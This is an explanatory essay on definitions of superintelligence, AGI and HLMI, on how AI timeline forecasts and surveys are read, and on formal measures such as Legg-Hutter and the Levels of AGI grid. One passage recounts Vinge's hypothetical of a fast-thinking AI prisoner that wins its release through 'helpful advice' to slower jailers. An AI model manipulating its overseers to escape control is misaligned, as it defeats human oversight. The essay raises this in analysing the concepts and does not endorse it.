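# Superintelligence: how the term is defined, used in forecasts and quoted

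## The words a reader needs: AGI, superintelligence and forecast

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field of thought. Most people now meet the word in a forecast, such as "experts expect superintelligence by year X". For example, the news site Defense One published Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) on 19 November 2026 with the headline "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year".

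A reader cannot tell from that line what the machine would have to be able to do. The phrase "may arrive as soon as" could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance. Readers also need to know that the line dates from 2026 to work out that "next year" means 2027. The headline states no conditions, although forecasters often assume one, such as that nobody deliberately slows the work down.

Nine days earlier the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had published a more complete forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, that an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than only the world's best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that a broader system, able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before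 2028. People can dispute these forecasts and, in 2028, check whether they were right.

The date of a forecast matters because forecasters change their minds. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034. By November its members were expecting fast progress within a year or so. The two forecasts are for different milestones, so their dates can't be directly compared. A writer who cites the group without giving a month could mean either view.

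### What the names mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from a program that only plays chess or only translates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe an AGI as able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They treat AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold, and some of these concepts require much more capability than others.

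High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is the term that most surveys of AI researchers use. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined it for a questionnaire they sent out in 2012 and 2013, because they wanted a name that respondents would not connect with any particular camp. They defined HLMI as machine intelligence that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about HLMI for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Under their much stricter definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The HLMI dates from the two surveys are therefore forecasts of different levels of capability. The two definitions are easy to mix up, and Sarma and colleagues at one point attach the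 older one to the newer survey's results.

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 when Grace and colleagues asked about every task, but the even-odds date was 2116 when they asked about the automation of every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues could not explain why they were not. In the newest round, which the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the dates were still far apart, at 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* presents evidence that the HLMI figures have circulated far more widely than the later dates for occupations.

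The term "transformative AI" describes a system's effect, not its intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when its effects later show up in the economy. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. Software spreads faster than that, but the distinction still explains some apparent disagreements about AI. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

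People who talk about their "timelines" may mean the time until some other event. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the November forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists several such events, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome and the point at which AIs are visibly in charge.

Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. Writers often call a machine with this level of intellect artificial superintelligence, or ASI. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts that he thought it would be the last invention people need ever make. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, took up the idea in a 1993 essay and called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a "singularity". The philosopher Nick Bostrom then popularized the current term with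 his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

### The usual order and the trouble with it

Writers usually place the levels of ability on a line like this:

AGI (level with people) → HLMI as worded in 2023 (ahead of workers at every task) → superintelligence (far ahead of everyone at nearly everything)

Müller and Bostrom's older term, HLMI, belongs near the left end, beside AGI. Transformative AI has no fixed place because it is defined by its effects. A system well short of AGI might transform an economy, while a superintelligence used only inside its developer's company might change little elsewhere for a while.

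Researchers seem to use the words in roughly this order. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 of them in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report of the poll, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed and 5.9% thought that superintelligence did. The sample is small, but the result fits that order.

The line treats ability as one quantity that rises evenly, but AI has not developed that way. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, calls its capabilities "spiky". In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, a report of a talk from October 2026, Turner described AI as already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics, where OpenAI's internal models had solved several decades-old problems, but still liable to fall short in common sense. Sarma and colleagues use the word "jagged" for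 the same unevenness.

Researchers have also guessed wrongly about which tasks AI would do unusually well. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected machines to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22, and solve long-standing open problems within 27, or by about 2050.

When abilities are this uneven, the order of the milestones can depend on their definitions. HLMI in the 2023 sense requires machines to do every task, and to do it more cheaply than a worker. A system far better than any human at mathematics, strategy and programming would not qualify if it could not wire a house, or if it was more expensive to run than human workers. It might still count as superintelligence under a definition that requires only that it outperform humans in nearly all cognitive fields, so HLMI need not come first.

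### The intelligence explosion

Many forecasts of superintelligence combine a forecast of AGI with a guess about what happens next. The guess usually rests on an argument that goes back to Good. If people build an AI about as good as they are at intellectual work, it can help design a better AI, because designing AI is intellectual work. The better AI is also a better designer, so the cycle repeats, perhaps faster each time, in what is called an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz relies on a short version of this argument when he writes that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AIs that outdo people at everything else.

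The most disputable step in the argument is the claim that more and better researchers would lead to faster progress. Research also needs experiments, which require chips and electricity, and better thinking can't quickly produce more of either. Good ideas may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If these factors limit research, automating it would speed up progress for a while, and then the pace would settle. Proponents reply that cleverer researchers would learn more from each experiment.

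Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about a version of this argument, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years once AI does nearly all research and development. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely to be right as wrong. In the same survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans was only 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in the summer of 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies.

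Newer evidence comes from inside one of those companies. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself caused most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. So part of the loop appears to be running, but a speed-up of this size at one company is far short of the tenfold acceleration of technology in general that Grace and colleagues asked about. The two sides disagree about whether the first leads to the second.

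A forecast for superintelligence can depend more on the expected gap after AGI than on the date of AGI. Suppose two forecasters both learn that HLMI will arrive in 2040. One expects an intelligence explosion and predicts superintelligence in 2042. The other holds the median views in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. This forecaster would see only a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2042. Headlines could give the two forecasters dates for superintelligence that are decades apart, even though they agree about HLMI.

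### Probabilities, medians and conditions

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes about when AGI will arrive. The forecaster gives some probability to next year, some to each year after it, and usually some to AGI never arriving. Together these form a probability distribution over dates. The median is the date by which the probabilities add up to 50%, which means the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then, not that they expect it in that year.

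Here is an invented forecaster, who thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI will not arrive this century.

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived | The same, if AGI arrives by 2100 at all |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 27% |
| 2035 | 40% | 53% |
| 2045 | 60% | 80% |
| 2100 | 75% | 100% |

The middle column passes 50% at about 2040, which is this person's median. The right-hand column shows what the same forecast implies if we assume that AGI comes by 2100. That assumption rules out the 25% given to "later or never", so we divide every other figure by 0.75, and the median moves to 2035. This is a conditional forecast, meaning one that holds only if something else is true. Anybody who quotes "2035" without the condition makes the forecaster's median seem five years earlier than it is.

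Real forecasts have the same parts. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 as well as the 50% chance by 2047, so a journalist could have based "as soon as 2027" on a real figure. The forecast was also conditional, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that human science continues without major negative disruption, which rules out a world war, for example.

In surveys the word "median" often has two senses. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, which is that person's own median. They then took the middle answer, 2040, which is the median across respondents. The average of the same answers was 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late dates raised the average. Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% question, and Müller and Bostrom left them out of both figures, so 2040 is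 the median only among respondents who gave a year.

Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in spring 2026, leaves a condition out of one of its headings. The paper describes a survey of a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters. The organisers asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert put the likelihood at 80%. Assuming it did happen, the experts' median answers for timing were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The heading above these results gives a median forecast of AGI "by 2050" without that assumption. Multiplying by 0.8 to account for it gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance then reaches 50% in the late 2050s, seven or eight years later than the date in the heading.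 These figures are approximate because medians taken from many different people do not multiply exactly.

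## Reading a definition: better than whom, at what and by how much

Most definitions of superintelligence are one sentence long, and they sound so alike that writers treat them as interchangeable. Five questions bring out the differences:

- Whom does the machine have to beat? This is the comparison class, which could be an average person, the best specialist in each field or a large organisation.
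- In how many fields does it have to be ahead? This is the breadth.
- How far ahead does it have to be? This is the margin. A plain "better than" sets it close to zero.
- Does speed count? A mind that works exactly like a person's, but a thousand times faster, would finish far more work without having any idea that a person couldn't eventually have.
- Does a group count as one intellect? If so, a company or a network of computers could qualify even though none of its members would.

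The comparison class can be ambiguous even when it looks clear. No single person is the world's best at chess, diplomacy and proving theorems, so "smarter than the smartest human" could mean better than the best all-rounder or better than the best person in each field. The second standard is much harder to meet.

### From Good to Chalmers

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". "Any man" includes every specialist, so the machine must be far better than the best person at every intellectual activity. No machine could meet this definition literally, because some intellectual activities have a ceiling. For example, two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine could far surpass them.

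The word "all" includes the design of machines, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on that. He thought that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Until then, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working closely together. A modern reader therefore has to decide whether "any man" may use a computer, since a mathematician with a computer is harder to beat than one without.

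In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote of greater-than-human intelligence without specifying at which tasks it would be better or by how much. He did distinguish "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would require more than extra speed. To show the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

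Vinge argued that weak superhumanity could still be dangerous, using the example of a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the jailers' time, and Vinge had little doubt that over some years the prisoner could give "helpful advice" that led to its release. He also wrote that large computer networks and their users might together become a superhumanly intelligent entity.

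A few years later, Bostrom (1998) made the comparison class and breadth explicit in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defining superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". "Practically" allows the intellect to fall short in a few fields, but Bostrom required scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that was brilliant at science but had poor social skills would not qualify.

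In an online *FAQ* from August of the same year, Bostrom (1998) used "greatly outperforms" where the paper has "much smarter". A human-like brain running a thousand times faster isn't obviously smarter, but it would outperform everyone on most jobs with a deadline, so it fits the FAQ's wording better than the paper's. The FAQ calls such a brain a "weak" superintelligence and reserves "strong" for an intellect that is also qualitatively superior. Bostrom added that the line between them may not be clear-cut.

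The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI+ and AI++ are both compared with the most intelligent human and differ only in margin. Chalmers assumed, for the time being, that a single measure could give every system an intelligence value, rather than counting the fields in which a system surpasses humans. He also ruled that extra speed alone does not raise that value.

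The mouse comparison makes AI++ a very high bar. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers considered the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade. Three centuries of it would add 90 points, which he thought would bring people to AI+ at best. So a machine could be cleverer than every scientist alive and still not be a superintelligence in his sense.

### Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's scale

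People who cite "Bostrom's definition" usually mean the one in the second chapter of his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, which covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The third chapter has another, which Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes as requiring an intellect to "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in "many very general cognitive domains". The third-chapter definition is stricter about whom the intellect must outperform, because it names the best minds, but looser about breadth, because it requires "many" domains rather than "virtually all". Wilks notes that Bostrom conceded this definition was vague.

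The book then describes three forms that a superintelligence could take, and the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has a short entry on each. *Speed superintelligence* describes the first as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Collective superintelligence* describes the second as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". *Quality superintelligence* describes the third as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

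Wilks, a computer scientist, objects that speed can't be enough, since very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. He is right about speed by itself, but Bostrom's definition already excludes calculators, which don't come close to doing everything a human mind can do. Wilks also doubts Bostrom's claim that any one of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the others, because faster processors haven't by themselves made AI better in quality. But Bostrom was describing a whole mind that works faster, and it could spend the extra time looking for better methods.

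The difference between speed and quality is harder to define. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the book's third chapter for an online reading group in 2014, drew a long discussion of it. One participant pointed out that a person with enough time could carry out the steps of any computation by hand, so a quality superintelligence might just be a very fast one. Another replied that following a procedure is different from working out which one to follow, since someone who could execute any program by hand might still have no idea which program would cure a disease. The guide also distinguishes working faster from having more people. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

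Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, rates a machine separately in each domain, meaning each class of problems. His scale, on a reference page at LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, has five levels:

- subhuman: worse than most humans
- par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others
- weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time
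- strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin
- optimal: impossible to improve on

A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The "optimal" level covers noughts and crosses, where a perfect player qualifies even without beating anyone.

Yudkowsky's page also describes a consequence that people could in principle check. A superintelligence needn't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but no human or group of humans should be able to tell in advance that its estimate will be 10% too low, because the superintelligence would already have corrected for that. Even one error that people could predict in this way would count heavily against calling a system superintelligent.

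The word "weak" has more than one meaning. For Vinge, and in Bostrom's FAQ, it means a human-like mind running fast. On Yudkowsky's scale, it means a narrow lead. In a passage that Wilks quotes from the 2014 book, Bostrom imagines a question-answering system that has absorbed the Library of Congress. He calls it "(at least) weakly superintelligent" because it knows much more than any human and thinks much faster.

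This table sets the definitions side by side. "Not stated" means that the author's definition doesn't settle the point.

| Definition | Better than whom | In which fields | By how much | Is speed alone enough? | Can a group qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far | Not stated | Not stated |
| Vinge, 1993 | Humans | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, for weak superhumanity | Yes, even a network with its users |
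| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much | For "weak" superintelligence, in the FAQ | Networked computers can; companies and the scientific community can't |
| Chalmers, AI+, 2010 | The most intelligent human | One overall measure | Any amount | No | Not stated |
| Chalmers, AI++, 2010 | The most intelligent human | One overall measure | At least the gap between that human and a mouse | No | Not stated |
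| Bostrom, 2014, second chapter | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly | Yes, as one of three forms | Yes, as one of three forms |
| Bostrom, 2014, third chapter | The best current human minds | Many very general domains | Greatly | Yes, as one of three forms | Yes, as one of three forms |
| Yudkowsky, on LessWrong | All humans | All cognitive domains | Significantly, unless already optimal | Not stated | Not stated |

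### When an organisation counts

Bostrom changed his treatment of groups between 1998 and 2014, and people who quote him often miss this. The 1998 paper excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because, in many fields, they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, Bostrom wrote that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The 2014 book accepts a system of many smaller intellects as a superintelligence if it performs well enough overall.

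Today's organisations still fall short under the 2014 wording, but for a different reason. A collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every current cognitive system, and those systems include today's organisations. An organisation could therefore become superintelligent under the 2014 wording by improving enough, whereas the 1998 wording excludes organisations because of the kind of thing they are.

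Suppose a developer runs a million copies of an AI, each about as clever as a good engineer. Under the 1998 definition, the first question would be whether the copies make up one intellect. The hardware wouldn't disqualify them, because Bostrom explicitly allowed networked computers. Under the 2014 definition, only their performance would matter, whether or not they made up one intellect.

Groups already do things that no member could do alone. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives three examples. Ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one, a hospital treats more kinds of illness than any one of its staff, and a trivia team may know more answers than its best member. These groups gain volume, range or pooled knowledge. The quality form of superintelligence is roughly about thoughts that no member could have, and none of these groups has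 to produce one.

A participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion thought that the 2014 threshold for groups undermined the concept. The threshold changes with the systems that exist at the time, and it seems to set different levels of ability for different kinds of entity. The participant argued that if something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, something similar should happen when an organisation reaches that level. Another participant answered that Bostrom mostly cared about a system outside humanity that could outperform the whole human race. Walmart and South Korea are more capable than any one person, but neither looks likely to become unbeatable or to improve itself explosively. This is a plausible account of what interested Bostrom, but it does not make the threshold more definite, and the second participant also called Bostrom's definitions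 rough.

### What the authors left open

Bostrom deliberately left open what the intellect in his definition runs on. He wrote in 1998 that it could be a digital computer, networked computers or cultured brain tissue. The FAQ adds a human brain with extra circuitry. A superintelligence in this sense doesn't have to be a machine, which is why the narrower term ASI is useful. Chalmers considered only artificial systems, but he counted a person with brain implants as artificial. He also fixed the human baseline at current standards. Otherwise, every improvement to people would raise the level a machine had to reach.

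Bostrom also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Chalmers similarly measured intelligence entirely through behaviour. He disagreed with the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who had argued that even a working emulation of a human brain might not have a mind. But his argument doesn't depend on who is right, because machines that produced apparently superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not they had experiences. Good raised two ethical problems, whether his machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle it once it was obsolete, but left both out of his definition. Vinge comes closest to including consciousness, since the first of his four routes to superhuman intelligence involves computers that are "awake" as well as superhumanly intelligent.

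The common claim that a computer can never really understand anything, even if true, counts against most forecasts of superintelligence only if the lack of understanding would make the computer perform worse.

### One machine, 100 fields

A machine tested in 100 fields might be far ahead of the best human in 80 of them, slightly ahead in 12, level in 3 and behind in 5.

The machine fails Good's definition, which requires a wide lead in every field, because it lacks one in 20 fields. It also fails Yudkowsky's, because a human does better in five of those fields, so its performance there can't be "optimal". In the other 15, where it is level or slightly ahead, its performance would count as optimal if it is already doing as well as anything could.

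Bostrom's 1998 definition probably excludes the machine too. The machine is ahead in 92 of the 100 fields but "much" smarter in only 80, which is not "practically every field" in ordinary English. If social skills are among the five fields where it is behind, it clearly fails.

The 2014 book gives two answers. The machine most likely fails the second chapter's definition, because 80 out of 100 fields is not "virtually all", though someone could argue that the other 20 aren't "of interest". It passes the third chapter's definition if the 80 fields are very general, because 80 is certainly "many". Loose paraphrases add to the confusion. The EA Forum's general entry on superintelligence requires performance vastly beyond any human's across "all relevant domains". This wording drops "virtually" and would exclude the machine unless someone called the other 20 fields irrelevant.

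The machine almost certainly counts as AI+. Suppose a wide lead scores 10 points, a slight lead 1 and a deficit −10. If all fields have equal weight, the machine's total against the best humans in each field is 762 points. The total would turn negative only if each of its five weak fields had more than 16 times the weight of an ordinary field.

This profile doesn't include enough information to apply several of the definitions. Whether the machine counts as AI++ depends on whether "far ahead" means a gap anything like the one between a person and a mouse. Vinge's distinction depends on where the lead comes from. If the best humans could catch up given a thousand times as long, the machine has only weak superhumanity. The profile also omits the machine's speed and whether it consists of many smaller systems, so we can't tell which of Bostrom's three forms, if any, it would take.

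The number of fields is arbitrary. Merging the 12 fields where the machine has a slight lead into one broad field, and the eight where it is level or behind into another, leaves 82 fields. The machine is far ahead in 80 of them, or 98%, which seems to fit "practically every field", although the machine hasn't changed. None of these authors gives a rule for dividing human thought into fields, so anyone who reports a percentage of fields needs to publish the list.

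The imaginary machine's weakness in five fields may also be less significant than it seems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that if AI ability doesn't lie on a single scale, a system's odd errors don't by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. An excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, isn't evidence of broad ability either. The paper discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's division of "hyperintelligent" AI into superintelligence and "savant" AI, a name that suggests brilliance in some areas and weakness in others. The imaginary machine seems to fall somewhere between the two categories.

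### Whether the vagueness matters

One objection is that "greatly" and "virtually all" are too vague, since two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is superintelligent. Some critics think the problem goes beyond these words. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is how it treats intelligence itself. Kelly (2017) goes further, arguing in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Chalmers that any measure people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to capture. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would be enormously significant.

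The best defence of these definitions is that they were written for use in arguments, which need less precision than tests. In Good's argument, the machine sets off an intelligence explosion because it is better than people at designing machines. That step doesn't depend on whether the machine also writes better poetry, so Good didn't need to say how many fields "all" includes or how to score them.

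Chalmers showed that the argument can do without the word "intelligence". He replaced it with two abilities. A system with more of the first ability must be able to build a system with proportionately more again, and programming ability is a candidate. The second is something people care about, such as skill at a particular kind of reasoning, and it must rise when the first rises far enough. If people can build a machine that exceeds them in the first ability, and nothing intervenes, both abilities will explode. This answers much of Kelly's objection, because each ability needs only its own scale. It leaves open whether the two abilities do rise together in machines, a question Chalmers considered far from trivial.

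The defence is incomplete, because the margin can matter even within the argument. Chalmers considered a case of diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation of machines, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, they add up to only about 21%, however many generations follow. Starting from the level of the cleverest human, that would be enough for AI+ but far short of AI++. Whether the result counts as "superintelligence" depends on how large a margin "greatly" requires.

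Two people could accept Chalmers's whole argument and still disagree about whether the machine with 80 wide leads is a superintelligence. Someone who has to settle a bet or judge a company's announcement needs a more precise definition than any of these, so other authors have tried formulas, levels and panels of experts.

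## Definitions that try to measure: formulas, levels and groups of experts

One way to make a definition precise is to write it as a formula. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, reduced them to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and gave each part of that phrase a mathematical meaning. The formula doesn't refer to humans, so nobody has to decide which humans a machine must beat.

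### The Legg-Hutter measure

In this framework, an agent is anything that acts, such as a program or a person pressing buttons, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a game or a puzzle. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, which is right in half the rounds.

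Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
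- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular idealised computer, called the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Sigma$ means that we multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and add up the results.

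Because there are infinitely many environments, some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. They illustrate the principle with the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

A toy case shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there were only two environments.

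| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.2, or about 0.119. Agent B scores 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.03125 × 1.0, or about 0.106. A scores higher, although its plain average is only 0.55 and B's is 0.8, because the first environment has four times the weight of the second. If the second environment had a complexity of 4 bits, its weight would double and B would score higher, at about 0.138 to A's 0.125.

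Specialized systems score poorly on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played superbly but could do nothing else, and the measure gives little weight to environments as complex as chess. Legg and Hutter conclude that a very basic learning program, which keeps a table of the actions that have led to rewards, would score higher than Deep Blue.

Speed of thought doesn't affect the score. The environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so a human mind running a thousand times faster would score the same as the original. Bostrom's "speed superintelligence" could therefore have an ordinary human score.

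The scale's upper limit is the score of AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described some years earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and $2^{-K}$ sets the initial probability of each hypothesis. It updates these probabilities after every observation. Before each move, it considers all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No agent can score higher, because AIXI maximises the same weighted sum that the formula computes. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes, this holds provided that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. AIXI can still lose to a specialist in a particular environment.

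Legg and Hutter call AIXI a "super intelligent agent", but they don't mark any point below it at which superintelligence begins.

### Why nobody has an exact score

Nobody can place a human or AI exactly on this scale, mainly because nobody can compute $K$. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling which will eventually stop. A researcher can find a short program, which gives an upper limit for $K$, but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists. AIXI also depends on $K$, so nobody can build it.

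Legg and Hutter were also unsure how people would score. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but couldn't say how they would do in complex ones, because much of the human brain specialises in signals from the human senses. They wondered whether a person's score would be very high compared with those of some learning algorithms.

It isn't obvious what to score in a modern AI system. In the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that AIXI is a method of learning. It should therefore be compared with the whole procedure that trains a language model, or else the finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

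The score also depends on the choice of reference machine. A description that takes 3 bits on one machine might take 13 on another. This is a minor problem for Kolmogorov complexity itself, because a program of fixed length can translate descriptions for one machine into descriptions for the other, so the two values can't differ by more than that length. But a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000, and in the toy case a single bit changed the winner. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

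Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses different weights from AIXI. Under suitable weights, any computable way of behaving can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their proofs build on what they call a dogmatic prior, a set of weights that favours an environment in which the agent never gets reward again once it departs from one prescribed way of behaving.

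Nobody would choose such weights in good faith, so the natural remedy is to require a reasonable reference machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity, measured, for example, by its number of internal states and symbols. Another idea is to accept only machines that a short program can simulate on some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

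*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the greater weight given to simple environments. Environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An environment of 3 bits counts about 10<sup>30</sup> times as much as one of 103 bits. Negotiating a treaty presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent's skill at it would hardly affect its score directly.

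Legg and Hutter defend their proposal as a definition, not a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind. Nobody can fully check for that, so they test real sequences for many particular regularities. If passing those tests were the definition, a regular sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. The same problem could arise if intelligence were defined by a list of exam questions.

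A practical test could sample environments at random and weight the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempts this and says that the original measure isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly. Any such test gives an estimate from a finite sample, and whoever runs it still has to choose a reference machine.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

Morris and colleagues took a more practical approach in 2023 with a grid they called "Levels of AGI". They judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains in its comparison of such schemes. The rows of the grid give performance relative to people:

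- Level 0: no AI
- Level 1, emerging: about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- Level 2, competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Level 3, expert: at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 4, virtuoso: at least at the 99th percentile
- Level 5, superhuman: better than 100% of humans

The two columns show breadth. "Narrow" covers a clearly defined task or set of tasks. "General" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A machine doesn't need physical abilities to count as general, although they would add to its generality.

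A system can therefore be superhuman without being a superintelligence. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints the grid with examples. It places AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish at level 5 in the narrow column. Only level 5 in the general column is called "artificial superintelligence", so a headline about "superhuman AI" could refer to a narrow system or a general one.

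The standard "better than 100% of humans" requires no margin, so a system that is only slightly better than the best person meets it. The standard also compares the system with individuals, so a team of experts might still do better.

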